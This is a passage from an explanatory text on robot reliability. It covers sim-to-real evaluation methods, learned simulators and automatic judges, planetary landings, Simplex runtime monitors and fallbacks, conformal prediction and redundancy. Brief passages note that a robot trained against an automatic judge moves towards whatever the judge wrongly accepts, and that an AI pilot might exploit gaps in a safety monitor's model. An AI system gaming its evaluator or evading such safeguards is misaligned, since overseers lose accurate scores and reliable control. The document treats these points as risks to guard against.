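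Measuring α directly can make the simulation redundant. If the simulated robot almost never fails, it takes 59 real trials without a failure to show that the real robot fails at most 5 percentage points more often. Those 59 trials would support a 5 per cent bound on the real robot's failure rate without any simulation. The method is therefore most useful when α comes from another source, such as long experience with the same simulator and similar robots.

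SureSim replaces the assumed allowance with a measured correction. Its developers, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of real trials and build a simulated copy of each one, with the same object in the same place. They also simulate many more situations that they never try in reality. The estimate is

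average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

If 760 simulated runs have an average score of 0.80, and the 60 that were also carried out on the real robot average 0.82 in simulation and 0.70 in reality, the correction is −0.12 and the estimate of real performance is 0.68. A further calculation gives a confidence interval for this estimate. The interval is valid however inaccurate the simulator is, provided that all the situations are drawn independently from the conditions the engineers care about and those also tried for real are chosen at random.

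An inaccurate simulator makes the interval wider. The correction helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores. When both sets of scores are equally spread out, the correlation between them must be above 0.5. A simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount is ideal, because a few pairs are enough to measure the error.

Badithela and colleagues tried this method, SureSim, with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. One controller had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. With 60 real objects, 700 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated results, the 90 per cent interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an interval that narrow from real trials alone. For a second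 controller, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20 per cent. When they tested that controller on a different set of starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation didn't help.

In a check with up to 50,000 extra simulation runs, the main version of SureSim stopped improving within the first 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. The experiment also didn't fully meet its own premise, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate library of 3D models, from which the researchers had removed those with no real counterpart. If the library's objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be too high, and the researchers could not detect this from the pairs.

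In Chen and Weng's betting method, an imaginary gambler bets on real trials, as in the method that lets an engineer stop at any time, and simulators help set the size of each bet. Their method needs neither an allowance nor matched pairs. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) had used a similar idea to estimate a robot's average performance, and Chen and Weng adapted it to produce an interval.

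There is one gambler for every possible success rate μ, and that gambler tries to get rich if μ is wrong. Each starts with £1. After a real trial with result y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(y − μ).

The stake, λ, is positive for a bet on success and negative for a bet on failure. To set it, the algorithm combines the simulators' predictions into an average success rate m and a variance v, with more weight on simulators that have predicted well so far. The basic stake is

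λ = (m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²),

though users can choose a more cautious fraction of it, and the algorithm caps it so that no gambler can lose everything. When a gambler reaches £20, the engineer rules out that value of μ. The values that remain form the 95 per cent interval.

Take the gambler betting against a success rate of 50 per cent, with advice from two simulators. Simulator A predicts 90 per cent success, with a variance of 0.09, and simulator B predicts 60 per cent, with a variance of 0.24. They begin with equal weight, so m is 0.75 and v is 0.165. The first stake is 0.25/(0.165 + 0.0625) = 1.10. A success multiplies the money by 1 + 1.10 × 0.5 = 1.55, and a failure would have multiplied it by 0.45. The success also fits A's prediction better than B's, so A gains weight. If the real robot keeps succeeding, the bets go like this:

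| Real trial | Weight on simulator A | Stake | Money after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.10 | £1.55 |
| 2 | 68% | 1.32 | £2.57 |
| 3 | 82% | 1.46 | £4.46 |
| 4 | 91% | 1.54 | £7.89 |
| 5 | 96% | 1.57 | £14.08 |
| 6 | 98% | 1.59 | £25.25 |

After six successes, the engineer can rule out a 50 per cent success rate. If there had been only one simulator, and it had wrongly predicted 20 per cent success, the gambler would have bet on failure and would now have less than a penny. The engineer couldn't yet rule out 50 per cent and would need more trials.

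Bad advice can't make the interval invalid, because the bets are fair whatever the stake. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, the average multiplier is

0.5 × (1 + 0.5λ) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5λ) = 1.

Ville's inequality therefore applies, so the engineer will rarely rule out the true value. This guarantee holds for any simulators, provided that the algorithm sets each stake before its trial and the real trials are independent draws from the conditions of interest.

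Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data, a humanoid robot following joystick commands, a four-legged robot with a weight swung at it to knock it over, and records of a wheeled robot arm finding targets. Its intervals were about 52 per cent narrower on average than those of nine other methods. The average reduction was 32 per cent with 30 or fewer real trials, and 10 per cent with ten or fewer. The method therefore helped least with very few trials, where engineers most need help.

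These averages leave out SureSim, which suited only the humanoid test, and two standard tests that don't guarantee the stated confidence. They also mix strong and weak competitors, so the gain over the best alternative could be much smaller. For the four-legged robot and the wheeled arm, the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions with a range of averages and variances, not simulations of a robot. Good guesses about the score were apparently enough, so the method takes little effort to use, but much of the gain is weak evidence about the value of realistic physics. In the humanoid test, three versions of a physics simulator did about as well as a far larger collection of artificial distributions.

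For the basement search, the choice depends mainly on what real trials the team can run. If it can't run any, the team has to assume an allowance and justify it. If it can rehearse in a few other basements, betting is easier, because SureSim would need a simulated replica of each one. SureSim could be worth the effort if the replicas predicted which basements would cause trouble.

### Learned simulators and automatic judges

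Building a replica by hand is slow, so researchers have started to use neural networks instead. A learned video simulator, often called a world model, is trained on recordings and then generates video predicting the result of a given robot movement. The robot's controller takes the generated images as input and outputs the next movement, and the network then continues the video. An engineer can set up a new simulated room from a photograph or a written description.

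Testing a robot in generated video adds two sources of error. The video may show a cup landing safely on a shelf when the real one would have slipped. A person or program must also judge from the pixels whether the robot succeeded, and that judgment may be wrong. A conventional simulator avoids this second problem because it stores the cup's position and can check it directly.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. They compare them by availability (how cheap, early and frequent the judgments are) and credibility (how reliably a high score indicates success at the task), and find that credibility falls as availability rises. People give the most direct judgments, but their time is expensive. Neural networks can score thousands of videos cheaply, but their accuracy depends on their training data. The most readily available signals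 come from the robot's own controller, such as its confidence in its next movement, which can be high even when the robot is failing.

The reviewers inferred the trend from four broad groups of verifiers, without measuring every verifier on a common scale. Written rules fit the trend less well. A rule that checks whether the cup is on the shelf takes almost no computation to apply and can be very reliable, as long as the computer has the cup's true position. A simulator provides that position, but in a real kitchen the computer has to estimate it from a camera, so the check loses much of its credibility.

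Developers of video simulators differ in how they judge the results. For VeoEval, a person decides whether each generated attempt succeeded. WorldEval and WorldGym instead use AI models that interpret images and text. For GigaWorld-1, people rated a sample of videos on a four-level scale, and the developers trained a model on those ratings to rate the rest. Wan and colleagues examined 13 resources that researchers use to evaluate robots or verifiers, and checked whether anyone had measured the judge's errors on the kind of material it would judge. They found such measurements for all except WorldEval and WorldGym, whose judges' errors on generated video nobody had measured.

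That measurement depends on which videos the engineer uses. The developers of GE-Sim 2.0, another video simulator, found that one judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real recordings and generated videos of the same tasks. They attribute the difference to visual flaws in the generated videos.

A gap of that size can distort a success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and a judge labels 95 per cent of its successes and 15 per cent of its failures as successes. The measured success rate is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 15 = 63 per cent. An engineer who has measured both of the judge's error rates on real recordings can use them to calculate the true rate of 60 per cent. Now suppose the judge labels 35 per cent of failures as successes in generated video, because flaws in the video hide dropped objects. Its accuracy falls by eight points, from 91 to 83 per cent,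 and the measured success rate rises to 71 per cent. If the engineer corrects this with the error rates from real recordings, the result is 70 per cent, which is ten points too high.

A judge's errors do more damage when a robot is trained to maximise the judge's score. Wan and colleagues explain that mistakes tend to average out over ordinary attempts, but a robot trained this way will move towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. They recommend scoring the finished robot with other judges not used in its training. If its score rises by 20 points with the training judge but by 5 with the others, the other judges support only a quarter of the improvement.

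Learned simulators could still contribute to a sound guarantee. SureSim and the betting method remain valid even with a poor simulator, so an engineer could use generated video to make the predictions and real trials as the evidence. Someone would have to judge the real trials reliably, but there would be few enough for a person to do it.

### Landings on Mars and the Moon

Neither method can help with a landing on Mars, because engineers can't rehearse one. *DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing* (Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell, 2018) points out that simulation is the only complete representation of the landing other than the landing itself. NASA's Mars programme therefore requires at least two complete simulations. For the Perseverance rover, a program called POST2 produced the official predictions and DSENDS provided an independent check. Using two programs is likely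 to expose a coding error in either one, but it won't expose a wrong assumption about the Martian atmosphere that both share.

Perseverance was due to land in Jezero Crater, among cliffs and boulder fields. *Landing NASA's Mars 2020 Rover with Terrain Relative Navigation* (2019) is a video from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the rover. In it, the engineer Swati Mohan said the chance of landing there safely was 80 to 85 per cent with earlier technology and 99 per cent with terrain-relative navigation. This system compares camera images with a stored map during the descent so that the spacecraft can steer away from known hazards. Shortly before the landing, Mohan told IEEE Spectrum that the chance was above 99 per cent, based on models and simulations.

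The Mars 2020 rover landed safely on 18 February 2021, the ninth successful landing on Mars according to *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*. NASA had also relied on simulation for the previous two landings, Curiosity's in 2012 and InSight's in 2018. Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* describes the Curiosity landing, in which a "novel and untested" sky crane lowered the rover to the ground. *InSight Entry, Descent and Landing Post-Flight Performance Assessment*, by Maddock, Dwyer Cianciolo and colleagues, covers the InSight landing.

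Three successful landings, like Autosub3's six safe returns, only weakly support the predicted figure. With a 99 per cent chance of success per landing, all three would succeed 97 per cent of the time, and with an 85 per cent chance they would still do so 61 per cent of the time. The landings are better evidence for the simulations than the count alone would be, because a spacecraft also sends back measurements of its descent. Engineers can compare these with the simulated range and may find a mistake in the model even after a perfect landing.

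The predicted improvement from the new navigation system is probably more reliable than the 99 per cent figure. If the simulation left out some fault that destroys 3 per cent of landers, the true figures might be about 77 to 82 per cent without the system and 96 per cent with it. Both predictions would be too high, but the case for installing the system would be just as strong. Engineers also tested a copy of the system over Death Valley in California, where the dunes and steep slopes resemble the landing site, so that part of the simulation was supported by field tests as well as theory.

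Simulation is more routine once a rover is on the ground. In December 2025, Perseverance followed two routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude studied images from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its plan. JPL ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending the commands to Mars. The rover drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m two days later.

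The 500,000 is a count of quantities the engineers checked, such as the rover's projected positions, not of simulated drives, and it doesn't give a probability of success. A check like this can catch a command that the rover's software would mishandle or a path that crosses a mapped hazard, but not a rock too small to appear in the images. The two completed drives add little evidence by themselves, since two successes in two attempts show only that the success rate is at least 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. JPL trusted the plan because of the check and its experience of using the same simulation for the rover's daily drives.

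The Japanese company ispace lost a Moon lander in April 2023 because it had simulated the landing over the wrong terrain. In its review of the flight data, ispace (2023) reports that the lander slowed to less than 1 m/s as planned, but at about 5 km above the surface, when its software estimated the altitude as zero. At that speed the rest of the descent would have taken more than 80 minutes, but the lander ran out of fuel before then and fell.

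The trouble had started when the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The ground dropped away, so the measured altitude rose sharply. Engineers had added a filter that rejected any measurement too far from the software's own estimate, in case the sensor broke. The sensor was working, but the filter treated the jump as a fault and ignored the sensor from then on.

ispace had simulated the landing many times. It had also changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its review found that the simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Moon Monday, a newsletter about lunar exploration, adds an explanation from the company's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie. The company had tested extensively for an earlier site on a plain, and it chose the final one only a month before the launch in December 2022.

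With that filter and that cliff, the lander was probably going to fail on almost every attempt, so this was not a rare failure. A handful of simulated descents over the right terrain might have revealed the problem. A million descents over the plain would not have, and neither would importance sampling or a stress test, because the simulated ground contained no cliff. The company had maps of the real terrain and could have simulated descents over it before launch.

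Shortly before ispace's second landing attempt, Ujiie said the company had changed the software and chosen the approach to the landing site more carefully. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon* reports that the second lander crashed too.

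## Safeguards that act during the mission

The filter that misled ispace's first lander was a safeguard meant to catch a broken altimeter during the descent. Engineers build such checks because evidence gathered beforehand can't rule out every surprise. The checks also change the guarantee from "the robot will succeed" to "if conditions leave the assumed range, the robot will detect it and do something safe".

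A runtime monitor does the detecting, and the safe behaviour is called a fallback. Suppose one basement floor in ten is wet, and the robot always hits something if it drives normally on a wet floor. A monitor that compares commanded braking with actual braking recognises 95 per cent of wet floors in time. The fallback, which is to creep back to the door, then works 98 per cent of the time. The chance of a collision on a wet floor falls from 1 in 10 missions to

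0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.0069,

or about 1 in 145. The search itself gains nothing, because a robot that creeps back to the door hasn't found the weapon. If the monitor also raises a false alarm on 3 per cent of dry floors, the robot can complete at most 87 per cent of its searches, compared with 90 per cent without a monitor.

### The Simplex design

Many engineers combine a monitor and a fallback in a design called the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to about 20 years earlier. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the learner drives until the instructor has to take over.

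The learner's place belongs to a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network. The fallback is a much simpler controller, which engineers can verify with the methods used for the stopping proof. Several times a second, the robot goes through these steps:

1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the robot could be by the next check if it obeyed.
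3. If the fallback could keep the robot safe from all of those positions, the robot obeys the command.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.

The safety argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works or how often it is wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, and adds that the fallback doesn't have to be as capable as the main controller. For the basement robot, the fallback could be the brakes alone.

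The switch has to happen while the fallback can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback, starting there, can keep the system safe from then on. The stopping proof describes a small Simplex system with braking as the fallback. The proof's 0.41 m gap leaves the basement robot enough room to brake even after the delay between two checks.

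The monitor also needs a rule for when to hand control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the robot is safe and stable. If the basement robot's monitor handed control back at the same 0.41 m, control might switch back and forth several times a second, so an engineer might require 0.6 m instead.

A cautious switching rule interrupts the capable controller more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares rules that engineers work out in advance with rules that the robot calculates as it moves. Calculating rules during the mission allows the robot more freedom, but a small onboard computer may not finish in time. A slower check also requires a larger safety margin, which could cancel out the added freedom.

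Some good fallbacks are too complicated to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. The computer checks each proposed sequence of commands before the system relies on it and keeps the last safe sequence in reserve. In a case study of groups of F-16 aircraft, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

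### Tests on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a related design, software called Guardrails, on a modified F-16 called the X-62 VISTA. In September 2024 a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force while Guardrails supervised.

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly predicted what would happen if the turn began now, and found the smallest margin, h, that would remain before the aircraft broke a limit. It then mixed the two sets of commands:

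command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the software intervenes. With β = 1, the fallback has 5 per cent of the control when h is 3, 61 per cent when h is 0.5, and all of it when h reaches zero. The pilot therefore feels a gradual handover instead of a sudden switch.

The radius of such a turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank angle of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to begin turning at least that far away, and earlier to allow time to roll into the turn.

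Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace. The measured g-force exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the software limited only the g-force it commanded, and its simplified model assumed that the aircraft never overshoots a command. Singletary and colleagues say that a margin below the limit or a more detailed model could remove the error. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

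If the 14 test points had been a random sample of flights, they would support a success rate of only 81 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The result is more impressive than that figure suggests, because the pilot was trying to break the limits and the tests were therefore probably harder than ordinary flying. An AI can also fly the VISTA, but a human flew it in all of these tests. The guarantee does not depend on who gives the commands, although an AI might find weaknesses in the simplified model that a human pilot would not.

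Military jets already use a simpler safeguard of this kind, called automatic ground-collision avoidance. It predicts when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. Ground collisions are the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots, partly because pilots can lose consciousness during hard manoeuvres.

### Conformal prediction

A monitor's predictions can be wrong, so its switching rule needs a margin for error. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing that margin. As Wan and colleagues explain, engineers run the predictor on unseen cases with known outcomes, record its errors, and choose a margin large enough to cover a given share of those errors.

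Suppose the basement robot predicts where a person will be one second from now. The engineers test it on 19 people, one in each rehearsal, and list the errors from smallest to largest. The 18th error is 0.32 m. If the robot allows for the person being anywhere within 0.32 m of the predicted position, that area will contain the person in at least 90 per cent of new cases.

If the new person is the same kind of case as the other 19, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has an 18 in 20, or 90 per cent, chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19. This argument does not depend on any theory of how people walk, and it holds even for a bad predictor, although the margin will be larger.

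For N calibration cases and a permitted error rate ε, the engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 19 cases, a 95 per cent guarantee (ε = 0.05) uses the largest error. A 99 per cent guarantee needs at least 99 cases, and a 99.9 per cent guarantee needs at least 999.

The stated share is an average over both possible sets of calibration cases and new people. An unlucky set of 19 people, all of whom walked predictably, would produce too small a margin. About one set in 20 gives a margin that covers less than 77 per cent of future cases. More calibration cases reduce this variation.

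### A robot that asks for help

A robot can use the same method to decide when to ask a person what to do. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists four possible actions, the robot's software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a confidence score. The robot keeps every option that scores above a threshold, then acts if only one remains and asks for help if several do.

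Conformal prediction sets the threshold. The researchers labelled the correct action in 400 example situations and recorded the score the model gave it. They then set the threshold low enough for the correct action to pass in the required share of cases. If the threshold is 0.2 and the plastic and metal bowls score 0.5 and 0.35, both pass, so the robot asks. If they score 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot uses it.

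Ren and colleagues also allowed for an unlucky set of examples by requiring the guarantee to hold for 99 per cent of possible sets. A robot with an 85 per cent target therefore has to aim for about 89 per cent.

They tested the method on two real robots:

| | Robot arm sorting toy food | Mobile robot in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Chose a correct plan | 76% | 87% |
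| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
| Completed the task without any help | 38% | 51% |
| Share of trials in which it asked for help | 92% | 67% |

Both robots met the target for choosing a plan, but the kitchen robot fell 9 points short of it on the task itself. The guarantee covers misunderstood instructions but not failures such as dropping a bowl, because it assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses and that its list of the objects in front of it is correct.

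The improvement over working without help is large, but the arm needed a person in nearly every trial. These robots used a language model from 2023, and they would probably ask for help less often with a better one. The researchers also tested a weaker model on the kitchen tasks without running the robot. The system still chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of cases. The guarantee therefore held for both models, but they required different amounts of human time.

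Asking for help works only if someone can answer. The basement robot might lose its radio link behind a concrete wall, and Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco when too many of them requested help at once. The method also assumes that the person's answer is right.

### Averages and changed conditions

A 90 per cent guarantee from conformal prediction is an average over all cases. If nine basements in ten are well lit and the margin holds in 98 per cent of those, it could hold in only 18 per cent of the dark ones and still average 90 per cent. An operator who knows that a basement is dark can't rely on the 90 per cent figure.

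A guarantee for each step is much weaker than one for the whole mission, as with the two robots that had to stay a metre apart. Ren and colleagues avoid this in multi-step tasks by scoring each calibration sequence by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the complete sequence.

The counting argument also fails if the mission differs from the calibration cases. People running from a fire might produce larger errors than all 19 people in the rehearsals, and the new error would no longer be equally likely to fall at any place in the list. Li and colleagues cite conformal monitoring as an example of a guarantee that engineers can't trust after such a change.

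The usual calculation can fall short even without an obvious change. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a robot that moved among other agents did not exactly meet its 99 per cent safety target. The researchers attribute this to imperfections in the neural network's estimates of the margin during operation.

### Margins that adapt

Several recent methods change the margin as errors appear. Many use a rule called adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the permitted error rate after every prediction:

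new rate = old rate + step size × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the margin larger. Each prediction within the margin raises the rate by 0.5 points. Nine such predictions cancel one miss, so over a long period the robot misses about one time in ten, even if people's behaviour changes.

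The guarantee is useful only over a long period. If the rate starts at 10 per cent, the proven limit on the difference between the actual and target miss rates is 19/T after T predictions. That is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 predictions, but 95 points after 20, which guarantees nothing. A robot that makes ten predictions a second reaches 1,000 in under two minutes. However, all its misses could still come in the few seconds when it is closest to a person.

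Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use the rule to decide when a fallback should take over. A neural network scores how safe each proposed action is, and the system becomes more cautious when those scores turn out to be too optimistic. They tried it on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles, with these averages over 25 runs:

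| Controller | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed switching threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive threshold, 10% target | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive threshold removed most of the remaining unsafe steps, but the car reached few goals with either safeguard. A step counted as unsafe if the neural network scored it that way, whether or not the car collided. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" because it holds on average over the long run and because they learned the fallback from data without proving it safe.

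Adaptation can make a robot too cautious to reach its goal in time. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) simulated robots crossing a 10 m square among 4 to 12 pedestrians. In one scenario, an older adaptive method produced such large margins that the robot took an average of 102 seconds, and no run reached the goal within the time limit. The paper's method took 39 seconds and succeeded in nine runs out of ten.

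CoCoNav first plans a path that treats the margins as preferences, then checks the path against them strictly. If the path fails, the robot tries a set of slower or stopping movements. Sometimes none of these passes the check either, because people are too close on every side. The robot then brakes, and the software records that it had no certified action. These moments appear in the guarantee:

share of time too close to someone ≤ target + share of time with an untracked person + share of time with no certified action

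Another term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The bound is unusually explicit about what can go wrong, but an operator can't calculate it before the mission because the last two shares depend on the crowd.

In the main simulations, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80 per cent of runs and collided in at most 10 per cent. Each of those figures comes from only ten runs, and a separate comparison in one of the same scenarios gave a collision rate of 20 per cent. Guo and colleagues also ran the method on a four-legged robot but reported no success or collision rates for those tests.

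*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) applies similar ideas to robots that update their model of their own motion while operating. Its safety guarantee also holds only in the long run. These methods suit a delivery robot that works every day much better than a robot on a single mission, where even the first miss may be serious.

### Monitoring a debris-removal arm

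Monitors can also reveal mistakes in the engineers' own requirements. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) describes monitors built for 8 of the 20 requirements for the robot arm that grips debris in orbit. Each was a small program that read the robot's messages and reported whether the requirement was satisfied so far, violated so far, or violated for good.

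To test the monitors, the engineers injected a fault by setting the gripper to hold a mock rocket motor with a force of 40 newtons instead of the required 180. The motor slipped out as the arm pulled, and two monitors caught the fault, one through the force and the other through the pulling distance. This was a very small test, with only one injected fault. The monitors worked from log files after the run, so they couldn't have triggered a fallback. In the log, the weak grip appears immediately before the loss of the motor, so even a live monitor might have had little time to act.

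The same two monitors had earlier reported violations when nothing was wrong with the grasp. The arm met every requirement in simulation, but the real gripper could not always reach 180 newtons, its maximum. The real arm also had a safety mode that stopped it from pulling the motor the required 0.3–0.5 m. Based on experiments, the engineers relaxed the force requirement to 100–180 newtons and the distance requirement to 0.2–0.5 m.

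In orbit, a live monitor using the original limits might have made the robot abandon a good grasp. The new limits are more realistic, but an engineer who relaxes a requirement because the robot fails it should check that the weaker version still serves its purpose. Here, the engineer would need to show that 100 newtons can hold real debris, which may be heavier than the mock motor.

Farrell and colleagues neither proved nor monitored three of the requirements. One was that the debris must be motionless before the arm touches it. The tests always met this requirement because they used a stationary target, but debris in orbit often tumbles, so a deployed robot would have to check.

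### Missions without a safe stop

The basement robot can brake and wait, but other robots need a fallback that keeps them moving. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands.

A fallback like this gets less reliable the further the robot has gone. Under a glacier, a damaged Autosub would have had to travel back to the edge of the ice. Suppose a damaged vehicle has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down in each kilometre. If the monitor detects the damage 5 km from the edge, the vehicle gets out 90 per cent of the time. At 30 km, it gets out 55 per cent of the time. Even with a perfect monitor, no switching rule can make the retreat from 30 km safe. The owner can only limit how far the vehicle goes or make the breakdown less likely.

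A lander runs out of options even sooner. Hovering above the Moon uses enough fuel each second to change the craft's speed by 1.6 m/s. A lander with a reserve of 100 m/s could hover for about a minute while its software looked for a better landing spot, but returning to orbit from near the surface would take roughly 1,700 m/s. Once it has too little fuel for that return, it must either land or crash.

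Monitors are still useful on missions with a point of no return. Engineers can schedule the last major check before that point, while a lander can still wait in orbit for another attempt. After it, a monitor can still switch to a spare sensor or choose a different landing site. But the guarantee is then again about whether the mission succeeds, because completing the mission is the safest action available.

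Stopping is also not a safe fallback in the weapon search if the deadline is close. A robot that stops in the hallway at ten minutes to midnight has harmed nobody, but it hasn't protected the million people outside.

### Redundancy and shared causes

When failure to finish is the main danger, an operator can send more than one robot. If each of three robots succeeds 85 per cent of the time, and one success is enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is

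1 − 0.15³ = 0.997,

provided that their failures are independent. They probably aren't, because a locked door would stop all three.

Suppose a tenth of each robot's failures come from causes that stop every robot. Such a cause then arises in 1.5 per cent of missions. In the other 98.5 per cent, each robot fails independently with probability 0.137, which keeps its overall failure rate at 15 per cent. The chance that all three fail is

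0.015 + 0.985 × 0.137³ = 0.0175,

so the chance of success is about 98.2 per cent. The mission fails five times as often as the first calculation suggested.

| Share of failures with a shared cause | One robot | Two robots | Three robots | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| A tenth | 85% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Half | 85% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

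If half the failures have causes common to all the robots, a third robot adds almost no reliability, and the money would be better spent on addressing those causes. The operator could send a tracked robot and a small drone instead of three identical machines, so that a wet floor doesn't stop them all. Extra robots can also get in each other's way, and they increase the risk of harm. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of injuring someone, three have about a 3 per cent chance of causing at least one injury.

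Shared causes of failure are hard to remove from software, even when different people write each version. In an experiment Knight and Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. On the million inputs that followed, six versions never failed, and the worst failed less than 1 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 130 expected if failures had been independent.

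Different students had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A vote among several versions can still be more reliable than a typical single version, but an engineer can't calculate the vote's failure rate by multiplying the versions' individual rates.

The parts of a Simplex system can also fail from a shared cause. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash the fallback or the monitor, however carefully engineers have verified them. If the capable controller runs on the same computer, one crash could disable all three. Putting the fallback on a separate computer removes that cause, though the two computers may still share a battery.

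### A complex channel and a simple one

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that there is a case in which engineers can multiply. Their system has two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and certainly contains faults. Channel B is so simple that it may have none, in which case it is "perfect" and will never fail because of its design. For the basement robot, A could be the navigation software and B a small circuit that cuts the motors when a bumper touches something. Then

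P(both fail when needed) ≤ P(A fails when needed) × P(B is not perfect).

If channel A fails once in 1,000 emergencies and channel B has a 99 per cent chance of being perfect, both fail together at most once in 100,000 emergencies. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B either has a design fault or doesn't before any emergency arises, so a difficult emergency that may make A more likely to fail can't also introduce a fault into B. The failure rates of two complex channels can't be multiplied in this way, because the same difficult emergency can cause both to fail.

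The circuit is perfect only in the sense that it meets its specification. Even if it cuts the motors every time the bumper touches something, the robot may still roll down the ramp. Littlewood and Rushby also considered monitors that act when they shouldn't, which adds a separate risk if the fallback is itself dangerous.

The two probabilities come from people's judgment, and one mistake could make both wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineers misunderstood what counts as an emergency, and that both channels would then fail. The total risk becomes

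0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001 = 0.00101,

or about 1 in 990. Nearly all of it comes from the possible misunderstanding, so asking a second team to define the emergencies independently would probably help more than further work on either channel.

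## Combining evidence and deciding whether to deploy

When an operator decides whether to launch, the evidence about the robot may include a stopping proof, a predicted 85 per cent chance of success, some trial results, thousands of simulated runs and a description of the fallback. Each item covers a different part of the mission, and some depend on assumptions that only another item can support. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often call it an assurance case when it also covers other properties, such as mission success. The consultancy NCC Group (2024) uses a definition in which the argument may show that a system is "adequately dependable (or not)" for its purpose.

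Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the safety case approach to a British committee on workplace safety in the 1970s. The committee found that fixed lists of safety measures encouraged employers to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they became law. Under the safety case approach, the organisation that creates a risk has to find the hazards itself and explain why its precautions are good enough.

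### A safety case for the biohazard search

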